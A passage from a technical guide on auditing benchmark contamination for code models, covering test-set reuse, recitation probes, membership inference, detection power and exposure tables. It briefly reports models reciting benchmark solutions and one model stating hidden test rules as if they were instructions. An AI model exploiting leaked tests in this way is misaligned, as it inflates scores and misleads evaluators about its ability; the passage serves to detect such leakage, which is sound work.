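Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compares selection with other evaluation mistakes across 2,047 tables of data, such as customer records, from which a model has to predict one of two outcomes. Each experiment runs a correct procedure and a version with one deliberate mistake on the same data and splits, then measures the difference in AUC. Singh and colleagues also used AUC for their specification judge; a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

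| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the data with test rows included | 0.000 |
| Stopping training according to the test score | 0.008 |
| Choosing among algorithms by test score | 0.013 |
| Training on copies of test rows, at a duplication rate of 10%, with flexible models | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Reporting the best of ten model configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |

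Picking the best of ten configurations or ten random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) raised the score on 92% of the datasets. Roth therefore ranks selection first among the mistakes to look for, although heavier duplication could raise AUC by more than 0.07.

The size of these effects is less certain than it appears in the table. The correct procedure in the configuration experiment picks a configuration at random, so some of the 0.040 comes from choosing a truly better model. Roth estimates that about 90% of the 0.040 is luck at the typical dataset size of 1,900 rows, assuming that the gain from choosing a seed is pure luck. But in another experiment, Roth found that the gain from ten seeds was only 0.016 for random forests, a common type of model, and zero for logistic regression. If 0.016 is the better estimate, luck accounts for less than half of the 0.040.

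The effect of sample size is clearer and applies more directly to code benchmarks. The gain from choosing a seed was 0.137 when Roth cut the datasets to 50 rows, but only 0.005 at 10,000 rows. Code benchmarks often have only a few hundred problems, so luck can affect scores substantially.

The ranking may not apply to code models. Roth's models are small and learn from a single table, and Roth treats the extension to text as an open question. A language model can memorise a whole solution during pretraining. Riddell and colleagues measured the advantage on MBPP problems with a perfect match in the training data, and it is far larger than any plausible gain from choosing among ten checkpoints. An auditor of a code model should therefore not treat copied solutions as the lesser risk.

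### Repeated use of one test set

The calculation for ten candidates assumes that the team fixed all ten in advance. Developers usually look at one score before deciding what to try next, which statisticians call adaptive reuse, and this can cause much more bias. Suppose a developer tests ten small prompt changes that have no real effect, but each seems to raise or lower the score by about one point. Keeping only the best change gives an apparent gain of 1.5 points on average, while combining every change that seemed to help gives about 4 points if the apparent gains add up.

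One way to limit this is the Ladder algorithm, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards. The server announces a new best score only if it beats the old one by a set margin, and it rounds the announced score to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 2 points and a best score of 70%, the server reports 70% for an entry that scores 71% and 72% for an entry that scores 72.6%. Competitors therefore learn nothing from tiny improvements, which are mostly luck.

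Blum and Hardt proved that, for k entries and n test items, the error of the best announced score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound depends much more on the number of test items than on the number of entries. HumanEval has 164 problems, so even without the logarithmic factor the bound is 0.18, or 18 percentage points, which is too large to be of practical use for a benchmark of that size.

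The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in the same year, can answer a wider range of questions. A developer asks how a model does on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two scores are close, the server returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and counts the answer against a fixed limit. The noise makes it possible to prove how accurate the answers remain. Roth prefers a stricter rule of only one assessment. The Ladder and the reusable holdout both need someone other than the developer to hold the test, so neither can protect a public benchmark.

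Reusing a test set has sometimes done less harm in practice than theory allows. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Roth treats the ImageNet drop as a sign that reuse had inflated the old scores. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, attribute most of the drop on both benchmarks to differences between the old and new images. Their explanation fits the results better. If reuse had caused the drop, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

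Fregonara and colleagues also measured the effect directly by training 36,000 image and text models. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then compared the setting that scored best on validation data with the one that scored best on test data. Choosing by test score raised reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language benchmark. These gains were usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

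When all 40 models were tuned on the test set, only 2 changed rank, but 18 overtook a competitor when each was the only model tuned on it. Readers can therefore compare two scores more safely if both systems have the same entry for selection, even when that entry is "score used for a choice".

Random search is a mild form of reuse, though, because each trial is chosen without using earlier results. A coding agent that revises a program after every score can fit the test much more closely. *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluates coding models by having them build other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol built two agents for database analysis that scored 99 on the development cases but 11.0 and 6.5 on held-out cases. In a separate run of ten building tasks, the final development scores averaged 70.3 and the held-out scores averaged 31.5. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, since a third of the held-out attempts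 produced no valid result.

Developers who let software search for a prompt or scaffold should therefore make sure the search can't run the final test. *Bad Genius* (2026), a paper on automated scaffold search, randomly divides 51 software tasks into four sets of 10, 10, 10 and 21. Sets this small give noisy scores. At a score of 70%, even the set of 21 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

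## Recording the exposure of a base model with undisclosed training data

A team can log its own test runs and search its own fine-tuning data, but most projects start from a base model whose training data only its developer can search. Riddell and colleagues could search the Pile and StarCoderData for MBPP solutions because both collections are public. Most developers release no more than the weights, so the base model's row in an exposure table often contains only "unknown" entries.

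When a base model's training data is undisclosed, three kinds of evidence can replace some of the missing information. The most direct is recitation, in which the model writes out a benchmark problem that was not in its prompt. Dates are less direct but easier to check. If a problem was written after the model was trained, the model can't have trained on it. Statistical tests compare a model's behaviour on problems it may have seen with its behaviour on problems it has not. They are the least direct and the most likely to mislead.

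### Recitation

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four public base models for recitation on 20 benchmarks. It uses "benchleaking" to mean that a benchmark's test problems enter the training data. The method relies on a base model continuing whatever text it receives. Evaluators normally show such a model a few solved problems and an unsolved one, then cut off the output when the answer is complete. The researchers removed this cut-off. For HumanEval, they gave the model three solved problems and a fourth to solve, and let it write up to 1,024 tokens, four times per problem. They then compared the output with the benchmark problems that were not in the prompt.

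After solving problem 66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its description and reference solution. Its copy of problem 67, about apples and oranges in a basket, included the original's misspelling "examble".

For the main results, the researchers count a problem only if the model reproduces the whole function header and description, including any examples, followed by the whole reference solution. They ignore differences in capitalization and spacing but reject paraphrases, renamed variables and other programs that would pass the tests. They count each problem once, however often the model reproduces it.

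| Base model | Statement recited | Statement and solution recited | HumanEval score | Score with fully recited problems marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 98.2% | 96.3% | 100.00 | 3.66 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 78.0% | 73.8% | 98.78 | 25.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 22.0% | 9.1% | 76.37 | 67.84 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 18.9% | 6.7% | 88.72 | 82.62 |

A match under this rule is strong evidence of exposure, because the prompt contains no part of the recited problem and a model could not guess a full paragraph of description, its examples and one particular solution word for word. ERNIE probably trained on a copy of the benchmark file, because it reproduced the problems in sequence. A model that had seen them one at a time in unrelated repositories would be unlikely to do that.

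Some benchmarks allow coincidental matches. All four models appeared to recite 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can write the other. The researchers therefore don't treat those matches as leaks.

#### Why silence proves little

A model that recites no benchmark problems may still have been trained on them. Recitation is detected only if the model continues with another test problem, keeps to the exact wording and finishes before the output limit. The model may also reproduce a problem only when the prompt contains a cue for it.

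A strict rule can miss much of a model's exposure to a benchmark. HumanEval+ takes its problem statements from HumanEval, but many of its reference solutions are different. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ statements, but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ reference solution. An auditor who saw only the lower figure might conclude that the training data contained very little of the benchmark. The gap on MBPP+ was also large, at 44.7% for statements alone and 7.4% with the public tests and solution.

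The researchers warn that finding no matches doesn't prove that the training data is clean. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the correct HumanEval entry is "statement and solution seen for at least 15 of 164 problems, by recitation; statement seen for at least 21 more; unknown for the rest".

#### The adjusted score

The last column of the table is the researchers' Anti-Hack score, which counts every fully recited problem as wrong and still divides by the full number of problems. With this scoring, ERNIE's average across all 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17, the highest of the four models, to 68.55, the lowest. MiMo loses 5.0 points, and the other two lose less than 1.5 each.

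The adjusted score is useful as a warning, but it doesn't estimate ability. It treats every recited problem as one the model could not have solved, which is often unfair. Hy3-preview-Base loses 6.1 points on HumanEval, yet it solved about 89% of the problems it had not fully recited, almost the same as its original score. ERNIE's 3.66 means that it solved all six remaining problems, which are too few to reveal much about its ability. The adjustment can also be too generous, because it gives full credit for problems that the model has seen but did not recite. On HumanEval+, ERNIE keeps 78.66 points under the strict rule, but only 1.22 if reciting the statement is enough for a problem to count as unsolved.

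#### Hidden tests

Many projects start from a model that has already been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The outputs of such a model can reveal exposure to a benchmark's tests as well as its problems. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro output rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench as if they were part of its instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats their experiment. One task requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

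Under this kind of prompting, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. During ordinary work, K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on 1. These counts are weaker evidence than a recited HumanEval solution, because an automatic judge produced them and a capable model could guess some rules, such as the usual range of a soprano. But Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule, which guesswork can't easily explain. A table needs a separate entry for these cases, such as "hidden tests seen".

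### Recalled fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Recitation is harder to test for in software repair, because a model trained extensively on Django code may reproduce a fix without having been trained on the benchmark. OpenAI used two approaches in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified.

One approach was to look for successes that the task description could not explain. Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those reviewed. Some tests require details that the description never mentions. One imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that names the function differently fails. Other tests check for extra features. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

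These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks from the description alone, an unexposed model would score about 84% at most. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, about three points below the level above which a score would suggest prior knowledge.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require an edit_only parameter, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. The model apparently learned this from later Django material, such as release notes, and not necessarily from SWE-bench. The advantage is the same either way, but the table should record the source as "later version of the repository seen".

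The other approach was to ask for the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its prompts as it went. A second model graded how much task-specific detail each reply contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. People then reviewed the examples for publication:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a Django login function from a short extract of the description.
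- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the Astropy library had changed, and quoted the removed lines along with the comment above them.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and supplied details of the description and the corrected pattern for valid usernames.

OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. The evidence supports that conclusion for particular tasks. But GPT-5 had the correct fix when it asked its questions, so its prompts could have contained clues that the checks missed. Several of the fixes are also only a few lines long. For these reasons, other explanations are harder to rule out than with a continuation probe, in which the prompt contains nothing about the target. The evidence also does not show what share of the 500 tasks each model had seen, so the entry for the remaining tasks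 is "unknown".

At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It did so because of faulty tests and descriptions, not new evidence of exposure. But broken tasks also make a benchmark harder to audit, because unstated requirements give an advantage to any model that has memorized the original fix.

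### Dates

Evaluators can avoid having to prove exposure by using problems newer than the model. They can also use the release dates in LiveCodeBench to plot a model's pass@1 by month and look for a drop at its training data cutoff.

Jain and colleagues found such a fall when they introduced the benchmark. DeepSeek's code models did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards, while OpenAI's models of the time stayed fairly stable. The DeepSeek models had no similar fall on problems from other sites. The most likely explanation is that they had trained on older LeetCode problems.

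Manley Roberts and colleagues had used the same idea in 2023, in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They treated the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT models as a natural experiment, comparing problems released before and after it. The problems came from Codeforces and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and the group checked how often each one appeared on GitHub. Among problems older than the cutoff, GPT-4 was more likely to solve those that appeared more often, even after the group adjusted for difficulty. Among newer problems, this link disappeared. Exposure explains the change, because the link should have continued after the cutoff if popular problems were simply easier for a model.

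#### Which date to use

A developer's stated cutoff often refers only to pretraining. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can use newer problems, so a model with a January cutoff may have trained on contests from June. The safest cutoff to use is the day the developer published the weights, because they can't have been trained on anything written later. An auditor should also record a checksum of the downloaded file, since the copy in the repository can change.

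For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the auditor needs a dated version, not just a product name. The evaluator must also turn off web search, or the model could look up even newly published problems.

#### Changes in difficulty

A fall in scores after the cutoff can also mean that newer problems are harder, and easier new problems could hide the loss of an advantage from memorisation. The best check is to run several models with different cutoffs on the same problems. An increase in difficulty should lower all their scores in the same month, but exposure should make each model's scores fall at its own cutoff.

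Recent problems are also scarce, which makes small falls hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 40% of 300 older problems and the same share of 100 newer ones in the long run. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 300 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

Even a fall of ten points could then be chance.

Altering old problems is quicker than waiting for new ones, but the difficulty may likewise change. MaxxBench, a benchmark by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a collection of long programming tasks. In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have relied on familiarity with the originals, but the changes may also have made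 the tasks harder, so these falls alone would not justify an entry of "solution seen".

#### Old problems with new dates

A contest can reuse an old problem, and a benchmark can repost one under a new date. The auditor can't search the base model's training data for the original but can search public collections that predate the model. If a problem with a recent date has a near-duplicate in TACO or an old Codeforces round, the date doesn't rule out that the model trained on the earlier version.

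### Statistical tests

Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behavior whether a particular item was in its training data. The simplest version uses the probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so the test flags texts whose tokens are unusually probable. The main source of false alarms is code that is predictable for any code model, such as a plain loop that adds up a list, even if the model wasn't trained on that exact code. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Tells* that tests on individual items perform near chance on real pretraining data, partly because a model may be trained on most texts only once.

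#### Testing individual coding problems

In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a membership test for code benchmarks. They fine-tune a second model, called a shadow model, on part of a benchmark. Because they know which problems it has seen, they can train a classifier to separate its behaviour on seen and unseen problems. They then apply the classifier to the model under audit. For each problem, the classifier's inputs are the predictability of five generated programs, whether each passes the tests, and how closely each resembles the reference solution.

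To measure accuracy, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on half of the test problems. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the AUC was between 0.89 and 0.95. It fell to between 0.81 and 0.87 when the shadow model came from a different family than the audited model, as it usually would in a real audit. On StarCoder-3B it was 0.73. In a test on a real leak, the method found more than 65% of 108 APPS problems that earlier researchers had traced to StarCoder-7B's pretraining data.

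These figures are encouraging for research, but the classifier isn't reliable enough to be used alone to fill in an exposure table. In the simulations, half of the problems had leaked. For Qwen2.5-Coder, precision and recall both averaged 0.89, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of unseen problems. If only 5% of a benchmark had leaked, about 70% of the problems flagged by the same classifier would be false alarms, or about 90% at the accuracy it reached on StarCoder-3B.

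The classifier may also raise false alarms for capable models, because it treats passing the tests and resembling the reference solution as signs of exposure, and a strong model will do both on easy problems absent from its training data. In the simulated leaks, the target models were trained on the leaked problems many times. Popular problems can have dozens of copies in pretraining data, as HumanEval's do on GitHub, but an obscure one may appear only once.

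#### Testing a whole benchmark

Weak evidence from single problems can add up over a benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) used 25 models to test three methods that combine such evidence. Only 201 of 335 evaluations (60%) gave the correct answer.

The methods fail for different reasons:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
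| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares membership scores for the suspect items with those for similar items the model has not seen | Mistakes differences between the two groups for exposure |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Has another model write the unseen items for the comparison | Needs more text than a benchmark contains to write convincing ones |
| CoDeC | Checks whether showing the model other items from the dataset lowers its confidence | Gives similar scores to the seen and unseen parts of one dataset |

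LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases on parts of the Pile, where seen and unseen texts were closely matched. It was less reliable on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its training data. It correctly identified the training questions of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, as part of that data. But it gave the same result for MMLU and DROP, two question-answering benchmarks whose training questions OLMo 2 had not used. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the method picked up differences in difficulty, style or construction between the training and test questions.

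An auditor who compares a model's scores on HumanEval and on newly written problems could mistake any difference in style or difficulty for exposure. A benchmark whose authors wrote all the problems together and kept some private would provide a better comparison, but few public code benchmarks have such a private set.

The synthetic comparison failed before exposure could be tested. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave the text generator only 2,000 samples, a classifier that never used the audited model could tell the generated text from real text with an AUC of around 0.8 to 0.9. Giving the generator nearly the full collections made its text much more convincing and raised the number of correct results from 12 to 23 out of 32, but no code benchmark has that much text.

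The study did not include benchmarks that require free-form answers such as programs, so its 60% is not an accuracy rate for code audits. Its size requirements still matter because LLM Dataset Inference used 250 texts per group to learn its score and at least 1,000 for the final test, while HumanEval has only 164 problems.

These methods also need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Lau and colleagues adapted the idea behind CoDeC to use only a model's ordinary output. They ask the model for the next token twice, with and without other passages from the same dataset, and check whether those passages help or harm its prediction. The passages tend to help with unfamiliar text but can disrupt the recall of memorised text. Using 16 positions per document, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.952 across 11 models, close to CoDeC's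 0.961.

That result concerns whole datasets, and the unseen ones were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in date or subject may account for some of the separation. Lau and colleagues argue that such differences can't easily explain why related passages would make predictions worse. This is a reasonable point, but CoDeC relies on the same effect and still could not separate the training and test parts of the Pile. Both methods are better suited to identifying the kind of material a model has trained on than to determining whether it trained on HumanEval.

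### What a negative result can rule out

A contamination test can find nothing because the model is clean or because the test is too weak. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves a limit on the power of any test that relies on a model's behaviour.

The limit depends on three quantities:

- m, the number of problems that the auditor tests
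- α, the share of them that the model has seen
- ρ, a measure of how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen problems, which is zero if there is no difference

If the auditor accepts a false alarm rate of τ, then

power ≤ τ + ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

For a benchmark of 164 problems of which the model has seen 5%, with ρ = 1 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.36 = 0.41. No test of that behaviour can therefore detect the exposure more than 41% of the time. For small exposures, detectability depends roughly on the product αρ√m, so if the exposed share halves, the auditor needs four times as many problems. The result assumes that the auditor knows how the model behaves on unseen problems, and that exposure to some problems doesn't change its behaviour on the others.

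An auditor using a particular score can turn this into a more practical figure. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen problems, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. To have an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false alarm rate, the exposed share must be at least about

α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m).

Shihab and colleagues measured how far exposure moves a score by adding question-answering items to the training of a small model, four copies of each. The shift was about 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. Putting rounded values into the formula gives the smallest exposure that an audit of two common benchmark sizes could be expected to find:

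| Form of exposure | e | 164 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1.0 | 19% | 11% |
| Paraphrases | 0.7 | 28% | 16% |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 | 44% | 25% |

An audit of HumanEval could easily miss 30 exact copies. Shihab and colleagues found no measurable shift when the model trained only on the answers, so even a much larger benchmark would not have helped. A large code model will have different values of e, and the auditor can estimate them only with problems known to be in its training data and others known to be absent from it. Such problems are rarely available for a closed model.

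The table is also optimistic because it assumes a very large set of unseen problems for comparison. With only 164 of them, the 19% in the first row rises to 27%. Shihab and colleagues also found that the formula underestimates how many items are needed. In nine experiments where the formula predicted 80% power, the actual power was between 1% and 74%. Simulating the exact test they planned to run worked better. It gave between 78.5% and 92% power in eight of the nine cases and produced no recommended number in the ninth.

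*CleanScore* (2026), another method for auditing models from their outputs, measures its power in a similar way. It adds an advantage of known size to benchmark items that show none and counts how often the audit detects it. Under its full decision rule, an audit of fewer than 200 original items has no power. It could therefore never report exposure on a benchmark as small as HumanEval, and a negative result there would not be evidence that the model was unexposed.

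### Choosing the entry

The base model's entries should state what the evidence shows about particular problems and mark the rest as "unknown". *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) takes this approach with benchmarks for AI agents, matching the strength of each claim to the evidence instead of labelling a benchmark clean or contaminated. Its comparison with similar public tasks gave positive differences throughout, but the main confidence intervals included zero, so it records the result as inconclusive.

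| Evidence | Entry for the base model |
|---|---|
| The model recites a statement and solution absent from the prompt | Statement and solution seen, for the recited problems |
| A recitation probe finds nothing | Unknown; give the number of outputs and the matching rule |
| Every problem is newer than the published weights | No exact copy, by date |
| Problems are newer than the stated cutoff but older than the weights | Unknown; give both dates |
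| Scores fall after the cutoff | Unknown for individual problems; exposure to older ones suspected |
| A statistical test reports exposure | Unknown for individual problems; give the false alarm rate and the comparison set |
| A statistical test reports nothing | Unknown; give the smallest exposed share it could have detected |

If a developer says it decontaminated the pretraining data without naming both the benchmark and the method, the table should list exposure as "unknown" and note the statement beside it. Filtering can leave many copies of benchmark material behind, as it did in StarCoderData.

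### Comparing two systems built on the same base model

A team that can't determine the base model's exposure can still compare two training methods by applying both to that model, because both systems then start with the same memorised problems, if any.

Exposure can still distort the comparison, because training can change how reliably a model reproduces memorised solutions. Suppose a base model has memorised the solutions to 40 of HumanEval's 164 problems but produces them on only half of its attempts. It also solves half of the other 124. Method A makes the model produce the memorised solutions every time and changes nothing else, while method B raises its success rate on the other problems from 50% to 60%. On average, method A gains 20 problems (12.2 percentage points) and method B gains 12.4 (7.6 points). Method A scores higher, although only method B has improved the model's ability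 to solve new problems.

Memorisation can also hide a real difference between methods. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base already scores 100% on HumanEval, so no method can raise its score there, and two methods of very different quality could get the same score.

The team can address both difficulties by repeating the comparison on problems newer than the base model's weights. If too few new problems are available, it can repeat the comparison with a second base model from another developer. Agreement between the two comparisons is weaker evidence than a result on new problems, because both developers may well have trained on the same public benchmark.

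## What a completed table certifies

A completed exposure table supports some claims about a score but not others. The project below is invented, with small numbers to make the difference easy to see.

### An invented project

A team starts from a published base model whose developer has not disclosed its training data. The team fine-tunes the model on 20,000 contest problems with solutions and uses another 5,000 problems for reinforcement learning. It also trains a verifier on correct and faulty programs for 12,000 problems. The system writes eight programs for each problem, and the verifier picks the one to submit. The system has no tools or network access.

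The team chooses its checkpoint, settings and prompt using 200 development problems. It then runs the system once on 300 final problems, which come from a public benchmark older than the base model.

The team compares its training data with the 300 final problems only after training, using the full sequence of checks from shared identifiers to human review. It finds copies of 6 final problems in the fine-tuning data and copies of 3 in the verifier's data. One problem has copies in both, so the team flags 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 problems.

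| Component | Training problems | 200 development problems | 300 final problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unknown: training data undisclosed | Unknown, for the same reason | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Fine-tuning data | Statement and solution seen for 20,000 | None, by the full sequence of checks | Statement and solution seen for 6; none found for 294 |
| Reinforcement learning data | Statement seen and tests used as reward for 5,000 | None, by the same checks | None, by the same checks |
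| Verifier data | Statement and solution seen for 12,000 | None, by the same checks | Statement and solution seen for 3; none found for 297 |
| Choice of checkpoint, settings and prompt | None, by run log | Score used for a choice | None, by run log |
| Method design and failure analysis | Inspected by researchers | Inspected by researchers | None, by log of contacts |

### Scores with and without the flagged problems

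The system solves 7 of the 8 flagged final problems and 176 of the other 292, for a total of 183 out of 300. The team can compute three different scores from these counts.

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 61.0% | 183 / 300 | What share of the benchmark did the system solve? |
| 60.3% | 176 / 292 | What share did it solve of the problems with no known exposure? |
| 58.7% | 176 / 300 | What would the score be if every success on a flagged problem came from exposure? |

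Readers need the 61.0% to compare the system with others, because published scores on this benchmark cover all 300 problems. The 60.3%, the score on the clean subset, is the better estimate of how the system does on problems its developers did not train it on, although the base model may have seen any of them. The clean score could be lower even if exposure had no effect, because the flagged problems may be easier than the rest.

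The 58.7% counts all flagged problems as failures and still divides by 300, the same rule as the adjusted score in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Suppose that a copy affects only the problem it copies and never makes the system fail a problem it would otherwise have solved. Without the known copies, the score would then have been somewhere between 58.7% and 61.0%, so they added at most 2.3 points. For comparison, the standard error of a score of 61.0% on 300 problems is

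√(0.61 × 0.39 / 300) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The eight flagged problems are too few to show whether exposure helped. The system solved 7 of them and 60.3% of the rest, but a system that solves 60.3% of such problems would get at least 7 out of 8 about 11% of the time by luck.

The gap can be much wider in real audits. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) looked for leaked items in 83 software engineering benchmarks and found an average of 4.8% in the Python ones. StarCoder-7b's pass@1 was 4.9 times higher on leaked samples than on the others. That ratio probably doesn't measure exposure alone, since people copy some kinds of problem more than others and popular exercises are often easy. Riddell and colleagues addressed this by testing the same problems on a second model that didn't have the same exposure.

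The team should finalize its list of flagged problems before it sees which ones the system solved. Otherwise it could settle doubtful matches in its own favour. For example, removing 8 failures instead would raise the score to 183 out of 292, or 62.7%. A comparison with a rival system must also use the same problems for both. If the rival's audit flags 20 further problems, the fair comparison uses the 272 that neither audit flagged.

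### What a clean hand check proves

Automatic matching may have missed some reworded copies, so the team picks 100 of the 292 unflagged problems at random. A reviewer compares each one with the 20 most similar problems in each training dataset and finds no copies.

There could still be copies among the 292, but this result limits how many. Let p be the share of unflagged problems that have a copy. One randomly chosen problem has no copy with probability 1 − p, so 100 of them all have no copy with probability (1 − p)^100. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean result becomes. By the usual convention, the team rules out any value of p that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

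(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%.

This is a one-sided 95% bound, so it gives an upper limit for p but no lower one. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warns against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. For example, after seven patients without hearing loss, the true rate could still be as high as 28%, with 90% confidence.

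The formula treats the 100 problems as a sample from an endless supply. In fact there are only 292, and the reviewer has read more than a third of them, so the limit is a little tighter. If d of the 292 problems have copies, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

C(292 − d, 100) / C(292, 100).

This is 5.1% for d = 7 and 3.3% for d = 8, so the team can rule out eight or more copies but not seven. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* uses the same model to plan infection tests for animal shipments. If seven copies went undetected and each produced a success that the system would not otherwise have had, the worst case would fall from 58.7% to 56.3% (169 out of 300).

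#### What the bound assumes about the checker

Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every copy. Vets face the same problem when they declare a region free of a cattle disease. As Meletis, Conrady and colleagues point out in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (2024), absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. A real test has a sensitivity below 1, so it misses some infected animals.

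If a reviewer detects only a share s of the copies, the limit on p rises to about 0.0295/s. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two language models, gives realistic values of s for an automatic reviewer. The language model that checked the training data for benchmark questions found 87.5% of the known contaminated samples in one test and 79.1% in another. If s is 79.1%, the limit for the invented project rises from 3.0% to 3.7%, and the team can no longer rule out nine copies among the 292.

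The team can measure its reviewer's sensitivity by mixing known reworded copies into the problems. If the reviewer finds all 20 copies, the formula for zero findings, applied to the misses, gives a miss rate of at most 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14% with 95% confidence, so the sensitivity is at least 86%.

A reader can only recognise copies that the similarity search retrieves. The known copies in the sensitivity test should therefore go into the training data before the search, so that the test covers both the search and the reading.

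The sample must also be random, because the formula doesn't apply to problems chosen by similarity score. Reading the unflagged problems with the highest scores is a better way to find copies, so a team with enough time should do that as well as a random check, which puts an upper bound on how many remain. Ruling out even a single copy at the same confidence would require randomly checking 278 of the 292 problems, which is nearly as much work as reading them all.

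Finally, the bound covers only the data the team can search. The base model's training data may include any number of the 300 problems.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Developers summarise audits in phrases that sound alike but need very different evidence.

| Claim about the final problems | Evidence it needs | Status in the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| No shared identifier | Canonical identifiers for all training and final problems | True for all 300 |
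| No match under a stated method | A search of all the team's training data, with its method and thresholds | True for 292 |
| No use by any component the authors control | The same search, a check for missed copies, and logs of test runs, prompts and failure analysis | False for 8; supported for 292, with up to 7 missed copies possible |
| No exposure at all | The same evidence for the base model | Unsupported |
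| A score that reflects ability | Evidence that the tests are sound and that the system did not get its successes by another route | Unsupported |

The first claim can be true but misleading. In the invented project, the 8 copies came from an archive that renumbers its problems, so none shares an identifier with a benchmark problem.

*K2-Horizon* gives a good example of the second claim. The K2 Team searched all its training data for runs of eight tokens that also occur in a benchmark question, then extended each match as far as the texts agreed. It scored documents lower if they contained the question without the answer. For the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, the team removed documents that scored 0.85 or more. It states that the search does not find paraphrased or translated items, so readers know that such copies could remain.

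The third claim covers decisions as well as data, so supporting it requires logs. This team cannot make the fourth claim because the benchmark is older than the base model.

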